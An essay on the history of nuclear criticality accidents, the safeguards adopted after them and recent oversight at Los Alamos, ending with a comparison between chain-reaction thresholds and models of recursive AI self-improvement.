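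The same vacuum system also carried organic solvents, which barely conduct. The solvent floated on the watery solution and extracted uranium from it, so the liquid the sensors couldn't detect steadily gained uranium. In the traps, watery solution still reached the sensors often enough to trigger draining up to four times a day. The sensor in the holding vessel sat twice as high, and that vessel had not drained for eight days when it became critical. Workers later removed about 65 litres of solvent containing 2.14 kg of uranium. The vessels were steam-cleaned every month, so McLaughlin and colleagues presume the solvent had built up quickly.

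### Measurements that nobody took

Other plants could have made the right measurement but didn't. At the Electrostal fuel plant in Russia, each shift was supposed to send a sample of water from the vacuum system to be analysed for uranium. In October 1965 the plant switched from 2% to 6.5% enriched uranium, and after the restart no shift sent a sample. One of the filters that kept uranium oxide out of the vacuum system was missing and another was loose. Twelve days later a vessel in that system, which should have held almost no uranium, became critical with 56 kg in it.

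By October 1978, water had been leaking for about a month into a tank of aluminium nitrate solution at a reprocessing plant in Idaho. The plant used the solution to wash impurities out of a uranium stream. The diluted solution also carried away uranium, and about 10 kg of it collected in a column that normally held less than 1 kg.

A chart recorder would have shown the level in the leaking tank, but it had run out of paper weeks earlier. The plant's drawings showed a density alarm on the next tank, but nobody had installed it. The operators were using an old version of the procedure that lacked the step requiring them to sample the solution. A 1974 safety analysis had identified dilute solution as a hazard, but wrongly assumed that the flow would also have to stop before there was a risk.

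### Thirteen years of deposits: Novosibirsk, 1997

The fuel plant at Novosibirsk relied on the shape of its vessels to prevent criticality. In one building, workers made fuel rods from uranium oxide and aluminium and etched them in baths of alkali and acid, which dislodged a little uranium oxide. The used liquid drained into a narrow cylinder, and a pump sent it through about 100 metres of pipe to two tall, thin tanks. The tanks were 3.5 m high, 2 m long and designed to be 100 mm thick, with steel rods welded inside to hold the walls in place. Steel sheets on both sides kept neutron reflectors away from the tanks.

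According to the design and the records, everything except the baths had favourable geometry, so measuring the uranium in the liquid seemed unnecessary, and the building had no equipment to do it. Stock-taking could not reveal a loss either, because it treated the whole building as a single unit and each batch left very little uranium behind. The plant filled and emptied the tanks up to 300 times a year, so if the uranium that investigators later found had built up over about a decade, each transfer left behind only about 8 g.

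In 1996 workers opened the narrow cylinder and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kg, about 69% of it uranium. Some of that uranium was enriched to only 36%, which the plant had not processed since about 1986, so the deposit had been forming for over ten years. They dissolved it, but nobody looked for similar deposits further along in the pipes or tanks. The criticality limits for those parts didn't require anyone to check for uranium.

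On the morning of 15 May 1997 an operator pumped another batch of used liquid into the tanks. Uranium particles began to settle, and at 10:55 the alarms went off for the first of six excursions. The liquid contained too little uranium to explain the excursions, so investigators searched the tanks for deposits and measured their walls.

They recovered 24.4 kg of uranium with an average enrichment of 70%, or about 17.1 kg of uranium-235. The design calculations had put the minimum critical mass for the two tanks at more than 100 kg of uranium-235, but those calculations were for tanks 100 mm thick. Investigators had to build a large measuring device to find the tanks' actual thickness. It averaged about 117 mm where the deposits lay and was 132 mm at several points.

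The walls had bulged, probably over many years, and nobody knows why. In a thin tank, most of the neutrons that escape do so through the two large faces, so a small increase in thickness keeps many more of them in. The hardened deposits lay mainly in the bulged areas, and the uranium in them was far more concentrated than in the liquid. McLaughlin and colleagues had too little information to reconstruct the accident, so it isn't possible to say how much the bulge and the deposits each contributed.

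The approval for the tanks covered uranium enriched to at most 36%. The plant did not consult the regulator when it switched to 90%, which has two and a half times as much uranium-235 per kilogram. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the regulator was still unaware of the changed limits in 1997, 13 years after the change, though elsewhere in the same review they date the switch to around 1986. Consulting the regulator might have led to a new calculation, but a calculation based on the design thickness would have missed the bulge.

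### A cleaning system in South Carolina, 2016

The Westinghouse plant near Columbia makes power station fuel from uranium enriched to no more than 5%. Its scrubber S-1030 cleans gases from the chemical process by passing them through sprayed water and a bed of packing. The scrubber was always wet and too big for its shape to prevent criticality, so the only protection was a limit on the amount of uranium in it. The limit for the inlet section was 29 kg, the smallest amount of uranium enriched to 5% that can become critical when it forms a sphere with the ideal amount of water and a full reflector around it.

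At the annual cleaning in late May 2016, workers removed 197 kg of green sludge and solid lumps from the inlet. This material contained about 87 kg of uranium, three times the limit. No chain reaction took place. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016) describes how the plant took six weeks to accept the result.

The staff believed the material was mostly fluorides with little uranium. In April, when a slab of about 20 kg fell from the top of the inlet, a process engineer told the operators to keep washing it with high-pressure water, saying it would dissolve. Two weeks later it had not dissolved, and he told them to continue. On 30 May the laboratory reported that the first samples contained 41 to 62% uranium. The staff decided that the samples were unrepresentative and that they needed a better method of analysis.

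A criticality engineer judged that the accumulation was within the limit, but counted only the material still in the middle of the inlet, not what workers had already removed from the sides. The accounting staff booked the uranium as a miscellaneous receipt for the following year. Operators restarted the scrubber on 2 June, and the plant didn't report the problem to the NRC until 14 July.

The plant already had evidence that its assumption was wrong. Workers cleaning the scrubber found well over 29 kg of uranium in the inlet in 2006, and they removed more uranium-rich material in May 2009, when the limit was 1,956 kg. Six weeks later the plant cut the limit to 29 kg, based on an analysis that assumed only minor amounts would collect there. In March 2015 inspectors found 64 kg of material in the ductwork, on its way to the scrubber, but nobody told the criticality engineers. That April the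 plant added a note to its own cleaning procedure that the trapped powder was usually 45 to 48% uranium. The final analysis in 2016 gave about 47%.

After the cleaning, the inlet collected another 5 kg of uranium in six weeks. At that rate it would have passed 29 kg in about eight months, so yearly cleaning would not have kept it within the limit. The NRC thought one measurement was too little to establish the rate, but it was the first the plant had made in 14 years of running the scrubber.

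The company and the regulator disagreed about how close the scrubber had come to an accident. Westinghouse (2016) told South Carolina officials that there had been no "actual safety consequences". It estimated that k was about 0.89 and that reaching 0.98, the plant's licence limit, would have taken another 310 kg of uranium. The NRC considered these figures very uncertain, because the composition of the material varied and Westinghouse had assumed a lower enrichment than the plant's average.

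The NRC agreed that the material was subcritical when workers found it, but said this was because most of it lay in a trough that happened to have a safe shape. The washing had probably moved it there. The inspectors calculated that the same material heaped into a hemisphere could have become critical. That calculation is the better measure of the danger, because the operators had been adding water and moving the material without knowing what was in it. In August 2017 the NRC issued an order that made the company's promised improvements binding, but did not fine it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse fuel facility receives order from US NRC*.

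### Errors that made the vessels look safer

The NCSD Education Committee points out that all 22 process accidents involved an excessive build-up of fissile material. In the cases here, the people in charge watched a proxy for k, such as a weight, a liquid level or tank thickness. Such a proxy can be wrong by a factor of ten with no visible effect on the vessel, since a tank at k = 0.95 looks and feels the same as one at 0.3.

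McLaughlin and colleagues observe that none of the accidents resulted from a faulty calculation by a criticality specialist. That fits Novosibirsk, where the calculation may well have been correct for the tanks in the drawings. A neutron count would have responded to the actual tanks, including a bulge that nobody had thought of.

Every one of these errors made the vessel look safer than it was. This is partly selection, because an error in the other direction would have led to a needless shutdown instead of an accident. But the staff also examined high readings more critically than low ones, and a plant that checks only surprising results will miss errors that match its expectations. The Siberian operator accepted a low figure for the wrong vessel without question, while the engineers at Columbia looked for a fault in correct figures because they were high.

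In the Siberian accident of January 1963, the vessel filled within a shift, ten litres at a time, and a neutron counter beside it would probably have shown a steep rise. But at Novosibirsk, the uranium accumulated a few grams at a time over a decade or more, so the count would have risen too slowly for anyone to notice without comparing readings taken years apart.

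## The safeguards the nuclear industry adopted and the fall in accidents

Plant staff kept losing track of what their vessels held, so the industry's main remedy was to build vessels that stay below critical even when someone gets the contents wrong. Companies also hired criticality specialists, installed alarms and began to insist on written procedures. American and Soviet plants had fourteen criticality accidents from 1958 to 1965 and have had four in the six decades since.

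### Wood River Junction, 1964

A plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap. It had been running for 131 days when it had a criticality accident, and no regulator had yet visited it. The process used trichloroethane, a solvent that picked up traces of uranium. Workers washed the uranium out by shaking the solvent with sodium carbonate in 11-litre bottles 127 mm across.

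This was tedious, and by 16 July 1964 a backlog had built up. A supervisor gave an operator permission to do the washing in a stirred tank 457 mm across, provided the solvent contained no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. An operator on another shift also learned of the method, and over the next eight days the two of them washed ten to twelve bottles each.

On 23 July staff cleaned out a faulty evaporator, found a plug of uranium crystals in a pipe and dissolved it with steam. They drained the strong solution into labelled bottles identical to those for used solvent. The next evening an operator took one of these bottles by mistake and poured it into the tank. His supervisor had told him that no solvent needed washing, and McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the operator may just have wanted an empty bottle.

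The bottle held about 2.8 kg of uranium, whereas a bottle of solvent at the 800 ppm limit would have held around 12 g. The tank went critical when he had poured in nearly all of the bottle's contents. He received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. Investigators found the label on the floor near his cart.

An hour and a half later the plant superintendent went up to the tank and switched off the stirrer while the shift supervisor waited in the doorway. The stirrer had kept the liquid swirling around a hollow centre. When it stopped, the liquid settled into a more compact shape and went critical again, probably as the two men were leaving. They received about 60 and 100 rad, and nobody realised there had been a second excursion until the dose estimates came back.

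Thirty-five years later JCO's crew at Tokaimura also replaced a tedious manual step with a stirred tank about 45 cm across.

### What each safeguard takes out of the operator's hands

Favourable geometry removes the most opportunities for operator error. An operator can pour any amount of solution into a sufficiently narrow column, at any concentration the designers allowed for, without reaching criticality. Someone still has to check that the enrichment matches the design and that the walls haven't moved, as they had at Novosibirsk. The columns also have to stand well apart. McLaughlin and colleagues warn that enough narrow vessels placed close together can always become critical, because neutrons that leak out of one enter the next.

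Neutron absorbers provide similar protection where a plant needs a wide vessel. Designers can fill a tank with glass rings containing boron or fix cadmium sheets inside it. The operator no longer has to judge how much solution is safe, but somebody has to check that the absorber is still there, because it can come loose, as the boron strips on the fuel did at SL-1.

An absorber also has to mix with the fissile material or sit close to it. After fifteen excursions in a holding vessel at the Siberian Chemical Combine in December 1963, staff poured in 30 litres of cadmium nitrate solution. The uranium was in an organic solvent that didn't mix with the solution. The cadmium solution sank and pushed the solvent up out of the vessel's rounded bottom, into a shape that happened to be slightly subcritical. When the staff began siphoning from the bottom, the solvent sank back and the vessel went critical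 a sixteenth time.

Mass and concentration limits depend much more on the operator, who has to count, weigh and rely on laboratory measurements. Plants usually set a mass limit below half of what could go critical, so that loading a batch twice by mistake is still safe. A concentration limit works because water absorbs some neutrons. Below about 11 g of uranium-235 per litre, it absorbs so many that no volume of solution can become critical, so a wide tank is acceptable. Where a plant depends on concentration in a large tank, McLaughlin and colleagues recommend several checks on what goes in and more than one way of detecting a build-up.

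A criticality alarm sounds only after the chain reaction has begun, so the only decision it takes away from workers is whether to stay and investigate. That can matter a great deal, because many accidents release most of their radiation after the first burst. The shares in the last column are calculated from McLaughlin and colleagues' fission counts.

| Accident | First burst (fissions) | Total (fissions) | Share released in first burst |
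|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, June 1958 | 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 1% |
| Hanford, April 1962 | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁷ | about 1% |
| Tokaimura, September 1999 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | about 2% |
| Wood River Junction, July 1964 | 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | about 77% |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | all |

All nine people who died in process accidents were within about a metre of the vessel, and the NCSD Education Committee puts the other serious exposures within about five metres. Leaving immediately therefore helps anyone who survives the first burst. At Mayak in December 1965, an operator was cleaning a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with gloves built into the wall) when a single alarm sounded. He had been trained to leave the area and go to the control room. When dozens of alarms went off, everyone evacuated to an underground tunnel. The vessel went on to produce about 5.5 ×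 10¹⁷ fissions, about 55 times as many as the assembly that killed Daghlian, but nobody received a significant dose.

Thick walls can protect operators, as distance had at Los Alamos since 1947. No accident in a shielded plant gave anyone a dose above the occupational limits. In a paper that Schlesser reprints, Hugh Paxton, the historian of the Los Alamos criticality laboratory, argued that it can be reasonable to accept a higher chance of an excursion behind shielding. He cited a January 1961 accident in Idaho that produced 6 × 10¹⁷ fissions but had consequences he called trivial.

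With specialist staff and written change control, people on the shop floor can no longer decide for themselves that a new method is safe. At Wood River Junction, a supervisor approved a new method orally, with a concentration limit as the only protection. A specialist reviewing a written request would probably have asked what else in the plant was stored in the same bottles.

Paxton thought such control could go too far. He wrote that detailed rules from a remote office encourage workers to think "Someone else is taking care of us", and that inflexible rules make operations awkward, which invites improvisation. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend making sure workers know why the limits exist and giving them the authority to stop a job. That authority gives operators more discretion, but only to choose the safer course.

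### Double contingency

Plants combine these safeguards according to a principle in ANSI/ANS-8.1, the American standard for work with fissile material outside reactors. The standard recommends, but does not require, that designs include enough safety margin that a criticality accident requires "at least two unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The strongest-rod rule for reactors has a similar purpose.

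Criticality specialists call this recommendation the double contingency principle. Under it, a mistake that people make every month does not count as unlikely. "Concurrent" means that the second change has to come before anyone has corrected the first, so an uncorrected fault removes one of the two protections for as long as it lasts. JCO was in that position from 1995, when its narrow columns began to hold six or seven batches at once.

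Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in a thousand batches. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in a million batches. If one failure in twenty has a cause that defeats both barriers, they fail together about once in 20,000 batches, fifty times as often. At Tokaimura the crew exceeded the limit with batch after batch, but all of these violations followed from a single decision to use the wide tank.

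Two rules covered the area of the Mayak plant where the December 1965 accident happened, and either would have prevented it if followed. Residues with more than 1% uranium had to go to another part of the plant, and no dissolving vessel in the area could take more than 0.3 kg of uranium. A supervisor had already broken the first rule by sending the rich batch to furnaces meant for poor residues. The laboratory's correct result, 44% uranium, would have revealed that mistake and, under the second rule, limited the load to about 0.7 kg of residue.

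The operator had written another batch's much lower result on both the record card and the container's label. By that figure, the batch belonged in the area, and the 5 kg he loaded would have contained only 16 g of uranium, about a twentieth of the limit. Comparing the card with the label would not have revealed the error, because both showed the same wrong result.

McLaughlin and colleagues recommend always passing on such data in writing. That would have helped here, but both rules would still have depended on one laboratory figure. A plant's barriers are independent only when they depend on different things, such as the shape of a vessel and the weight of a can.

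### What the 22 accidents had in common

McLaughlin and colleagues found several causes in each of the 22 process accidents, all of which could be explained by known physics. No accident resulted from equipment failure alone or from a specialist's faulty calculation. In every case, supervisors, senior managers or regulators were partly responsible. Many of the accidents happened during unusual operations, though McLaughlin and colleagues think the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. None happened during storage or transport, where the work is simple. Transport rules are also much stricter than would be practical in a plant.

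Findings that an accident had several causes, or a human cause, are less informative than they look. A thorough investigation will find several causes for almost any accident, and it can always find a human one because people design, run and maintain all the equipment. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* says equipment failure played a minor part or none in all 22 accidents, yet it also describes Novosibirsk as perhaps a combination of complacency and vessel failure, and the 1978 Idaho accident started with a water leak.

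If no accident came from a wrong calculation or an unknown effect, better calculations would have prevented few of them. No accidents occurred in storage, which suggests that the danger lies in moving and processing fissile material, especially in liquid form. DOE's *Guide of Good Practices for Occupational Radiation Protection in Uranium Facilities* (2004) reports that none of the accidents involved dry powders.

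McLaughlin and colleagues also trace at least one death to a supervisor who improvised to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed. They recommend that companies and regulators encourage people to report such problems and put learning from them ahead of punishment.

### From one a year to one in ten years

McLaughlin and colleagues put the accident rate at about one a year in each of the United States and Russia around 1960, and about one every ten years after the mid-1960s. The counts in the table come from the dates in their list and, for the years since 1999, from American Nuclear Society statements.

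| Years | United States | Russia | Elsewhere | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1958–1965 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1966–1999 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 2000–2026 | none reported | none reported | none reported | 0 |

A rate of "one in ten years" fits Russia, which had three accidents in the 34 years to 1999. The United States had one in that time, and the world had about one every six years. The periods were chosen with the accident dates already known, which exaggerates the contrast a little, but a tenfold drop in the accident rate is far too large to be chance.

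The fall in accidents has been credited to criticality specialists, the attention of senior managers, better data on critical masses, and favourable geometry. The effect of geometry is clearest in Russia. Before the country's first accident, in 1953, nearly all its process vessels were wide, because the plants wanted to maximise production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. Of the three Russian accidents since the end of 1965, only the one at Mayak in December 1968 happened in a wide vessel, which the staff were using in an improvised way. Another involved metal ingots, and the third happened in the bulged tanks at Novosibirsk.

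The evidence that written guidance caused the fall in accidents is weaker. The first edition of the *Nuclear Safety Guide* came out in 1957, before any of the seven American process accidents. The first national standards appeared in the mid-1960s, as the series of American accidents was ending. Standards may have helped to keep the rate low, as the NCSD Education Committee believes, but they came too late to account for most of the drop.

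The most serious rival explanation for the fall in accidents is that plants did less work. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the rise in accidents in the late 1950s to a very large increase in production without a matching increase in attention to safety. But they don't consider whether lower production explains some of the later fall, and they give no figures for the volume of work. Without those figures, nobody can calculate accidents per tonne or per batch.

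Lower production is unlikely to explain the fall in Russia's accident rate. The rate fell about elevenfold, so the volume of work would have had to fall by a similar factor in the late 1960s, but the Soviet Union kept making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons into the late 1980s. Lower production could explain part of the fall in the United States, which stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, the year of the Wood River accident. However, the United States continued to produce and process plutonium, so the amount of work probably fell much less than the number of accidents.

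The kind of work also changed as civilian nuclear power grew. Plants that make fuel for power stations mostly handle uranium enriched to 5% or less, and reaching criticality takes far more of it than of highly enriched uranium. Only one of the 22 accidents, at Electrostal, involved uranium enriched to less than 10%. A growing industry could therefore have had fewer accidents without becoming more careful.

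Experience must have helped too. Around 1960 many plants were new, and their staff were still learning how the processes behaved. At Wood River Junction the designers expected a charge of solvent to last six months to a year, but it lasted about a week, which is why there was so much solvent to wash. The effect of experience is hard to separate from that of the safeguards, because the safeguards were largely a written record of what people had learned.

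Secrecy does not explain the drop, although it could hide accidents. The Russian specialists who worked on the review had access to their own sites, and most of the accidents on their list happened when secrecy was tightest.

At the 1966–1999 rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide between 2000 and 2026 would have been nearly five, and the chance of seeing none would have been under 1%. So the rate has probably fallen further, or some accidents have gone unreported. The rate could still be as high as one accident every nine years, which is statistically compatible with 27 years without one.

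The evidence is strongest for favourable geometry, because in Russia the accidents it was meant to prevent nearly stopped while production continued. Specialists and management attention probably helped too, but plants made all these changes over the same years, and no source separates their effects.

### What the safeguards cost

A plant needs about thirteen columns 127 mm across to hold as much as one tank of the same height that is 457 mm across. The columns need space between them and have more pipes and valves to clean and maintain. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge the cost and the loss of production, and say managers accepted both. Paxton saw safety as a balance of risk against benefit and thought it "dangerously misleading" to claim that controls could ensure safety, since people who believe the risk is gone stop working to keep it low.

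Criticality accidents do little mechanical damage. According to the NCSD Education Committee, the most severe mechanical effect in any process accident was that a 1,000-litre steel tank moved about 10 mm. Early on, some plants restarted after a short investigation and a clean-up. Since the mid-1970s, accidents have led to very long shutdowns, and some plants never reopened. McLaughlin and colleagues found that administrative considerations, rather than the severity of the accident, seemed to determine how long a plant stayed closed.

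A plant can also lose years of production without having an accident. Los Alamos makes plutonium cores for warheads in its Plutonium Facility. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017) describes how technicians there set eight plutonium rods side by side on a table in August 2011 to photograph them. A few more rods nearby could have started a chain reaction. In June 2013 the laboratory's director paused most work with fissile material in the building because of weaknesses in its criticality safety programme, including a shortage of specialists. The laboratory restarted the work in stages over several years.

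### Los Alamos and its overseers in 2025 and 2026

The main outside check on the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created to review safety at the Department of Energy's weapons sites. The Board can make recommendations but cannot give orders. In its *Review of the Los Alamos Plutonium Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2025), it asked for yearly briefings until the laboratory finished a list of safety system upgrades. *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, quotes the Board's finding that inconsistent funding and other problems had delayed many of these upgrades.

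The Board's inspectors reported three criticality safety problems at the facility in the first half of 2026, all minor:

- In March, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026), workers delivered two containers of fissile material to one glovebox at the same time and exceeded its posted mass limit.
- In May, the Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) described a glovebox that had held one container of 2.84 litres, where the limit was 2.2, for about two months. Earlier inspections had missed it.
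- In June, workers stopped a job because a glovebox held more material than its sign allowed. The Board's *Resident Inspectors Activity Report* for 12 June explains that the sign was probably out of date, because the laboratory had changed the procedure and not the sign.

The laboratory gave the March and May cases its lowest severity rating, and the June case was not a violation. In March and June, the material stayed within the amounts that specialists had analysed, so the margins worked as intended. The June error was also on the safe side, because the sign was stricter than the procedure, and the inspectors praised the workers for stopping. But a sign that has not been updated to match a procedure could as easily be too lax.

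The March case was the most worrying because of the faults behind it. The conveyor's indicator lights and the communication system were out of order, so staff used runners to carry messages. The receiving area was poorly lit, the procedure was unclear, and nobody had coordinated the two deliveries. Faults like these can defeat several checks at once, so the barriers are no longer independent.

Defense Daily reported in 2025 that the facility was moving to round-the-clock operation. In May 2026, the federal office that supervises the Los Alamos contractor was about 75% staffed and expected to lose more people. Citing congressional auditors, Defense Daily reported in *GAO* (2026) that federal staff across the weapons agency fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in a little over a year, while the workload reached its highest level since the Cold War.

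These sites have also had fires. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reports that a fire in June was the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023. In October a fire broke out at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where staff were recovering plutonium from filters. They had done this before with small amounts, but that day they were handling quantities "orders of magnitude greater", according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. Neither fire was a criticality accident, but the one at Savannah River shows that people can still scale up a process before they understand how it behaves, which is also how the wide tank came into use at Wood River Junction.

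The Board has become weaker. It has five seats by law, but it has lacked a quorum since January 2025, and its acting chair left a year later, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. The Board's inspectors have kept working and produced 249 weekly reports in fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* (2026).

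In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it faced the worst access problems in its history. The Department of Energy had refused eight of its requests in six months, several of them for meetings or reports that the Board's staff had long had access to. Officials replied that some of the material was preliminary, internal or outside the Board's remit. They had also not handed over a plan for speeding up the production of plutonium cores, a project whose charter included re-evaluating criticality safety analyses and controls. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the dispute over the Nevada nuclear site was continuing.

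The Department also missed the January deadline for the annual criticality safety report that the Board has required since 2022. The Board wants the report's figures because it believes the Department often struggles to keep enough criticality experts. Three minor problems in six months are too few to show whether such lapses are becoming more common at Los Alamos, and the Board would have looked for a trend in the missing report.

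## Whether AI self-improvement has a comparable threshold

Physicists understood the threshold in uranium before anyone built a reactor, and some AI researchers expect a similar threshold in AI development. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use their AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next systems, which is an early form of recursive self-improvement. If each improvement made further ones easy enough to find, progress would accelerate, as a chain reaction does above the critical threshold.

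### Where the comparison comes from

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

In a 2008 book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of AI, compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. He used k for the average number of further improvements that one self-improvement triggers, and stressed the difference between 0.9994 and 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 on average before the chain dies out, while at 1.0006 the chain can keep growing.

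The second figure is the k that Enrico Fermi's team reached with Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, in December 1942. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the radiation would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

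A k of 1.0006 is about 9 cents above critical, though a doubling time of two minutes is more consistent with about 6 cents. Fermi knew where prompt critical was, and by either figure he kept the reactor less than a tenth of the way from critical to that point.

Fermi's pile stood under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago, without a containment building. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding kept the city safe, and that no number of inspectors and rulebooks could have replaced it. They think nobody understands AI nearly as well. They admit Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, had about three times the expected yield because its designers hadn't known that one of the ingredients would react.

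The claim that a reactor explodes once it is 0.65% above critical, the point known as prompt critical, overstates the physics. The SL-1 reactor went several times further and was destroyed, but the tank at Tokaimura passed prompt critical and stayed intact. The damage depends on how fast the reaction grows and how soon something stops it, and the same would be true of AI self-improvement.

Nuclear weapons also brought an abrupt jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes this jump from Yudkowsky's analogy, which concerns a single pile where adding material has little effect until the chain reaction suddenly runs away. Grace attributes the jump to the switch from chemical to nuclear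 energy and sees no obvious equivalent in AI, so the bomb's history is no evidence that AI will improve abruptly.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evolution as evidence that intelligence has thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they note that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and that only humans have been to the moon. This is a single case, and no species was redesigning its own brain, so it provides little evidence about k. They don't rely on it heavily. They think AI that surpassed people slowly would be just as dangerous, and that a threshold only leaves less time to react.

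### Growth that reaches infinity on paper

The philosopher Toby Ord works through the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research group Forethought. He starts from a common equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of an AI system's capability, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. Here k is a rate constant, not the multiplication factor. The exponent r determines how the speed of growth changes as capability rises.

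If r is 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last, which is half as long at r = 2 and 7% less time at r = 1.1. When r is above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so capability passes every finite level by a definite date. If the first doubling takes a year, that date is two years away at r = 2 and about fifteen years away at r = 1.1.

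Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The equation must stop describing reality by the date at which it predicts infinite capability, but it can still fit well for a long time before then.

A chain reaction follows the same equation with r = 1, where A is the number of neutrons. Each neutron has the same chance of causing a fission however many others there are, so the doubling time stays constant until heat changes the core. An r above 1 describes a more violent reaction, in a pile whose multiplication factor rises with its power.

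Economists derive r for AI research from two effects. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find as a field advances. But if AI does all the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In that case, r is above 1 if doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate is just above the threshold of 1, but the range extends well to both sides. The Forethought researchers put the chance of accelerating progress from software alone at about 50%, assuming AI has taken over all the research and ignoring obstacles such as regulation.

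### Solomonoff's example with a minimum round

The equation treats feedback as continuous, but a new AI system can't help with research until someone has trained, tested and deployed it. Ord therefore also models growth in rounds and calls the length of each round the generation time, as physicists do.

If every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however fast the gains increase. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit. The size of the gains matters much less. Ord shows that rounds that shorten fast enough lead to infinite capability even if each one adds less than the one before.

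Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, published an example in 1985. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4), so speed becomes infinite after four years.

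The second column below follows Solomonoff, and the third repeats the calculation with each round taking at least three months. According to Forethought, training a leading model takes about three months, though AI might shorten that.

| Time since the start | Speed if rounds keep halving | Speed if no round takes less than three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
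| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 years | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | about 8,200 times |

A minimum round length replaces infinite growth with a steady doubling every three months, or sixteenfold growth a year. That might still be far too fast for anyone to manage. Ord notes that even without an explosion, running at ten times today's pace would fit a decade of progress into each year. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as rounds shortened, settle into a fast exponential, and eventually level off.

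Fission has a further threshold at prompt critical, beyond which the chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons. AI development also has fast and slow loops. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

The counterpart of prompt critical would be a point at which the fast loops could sustain growth without waiting for a new model. Ord thinks a system that kept redesigning its scaffolding would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same. In uranium, over 99% of the neutrons are prompt, so prompt neutrons alone nearly sustain the reaction at critical. Nobody knows what share of AI self-improvement comes from the fast loops, but if Ord is right it is small.

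### A reproduction number for AI research

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposes the closest counterpart to k, a recursive reproduction number R = χa/σ. Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from round to round if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

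In Burtsev's basic model, R does not depend on how much money, computing power or staff a company has. Adding more of these speeds up progress but doesn't move the system across the threshold. Adding uranium to a nuclear pile, by contrast, raises k. In this model, the speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether AI has crossed the threshold. Godiva's operators had a similar problem when the sphere was above critical but the power readings stayed near zero.

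Above the threshold, a small gain can grow no faster than ln R/τ, where τ is the length of a round, the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. Burtsev assumes τ is half a year, so with R at 1.1, a gain would take at least 3.6 years to double. A uranium metal assembly with a k of 1.1 doubles its power in under a tenth of a microsecond.

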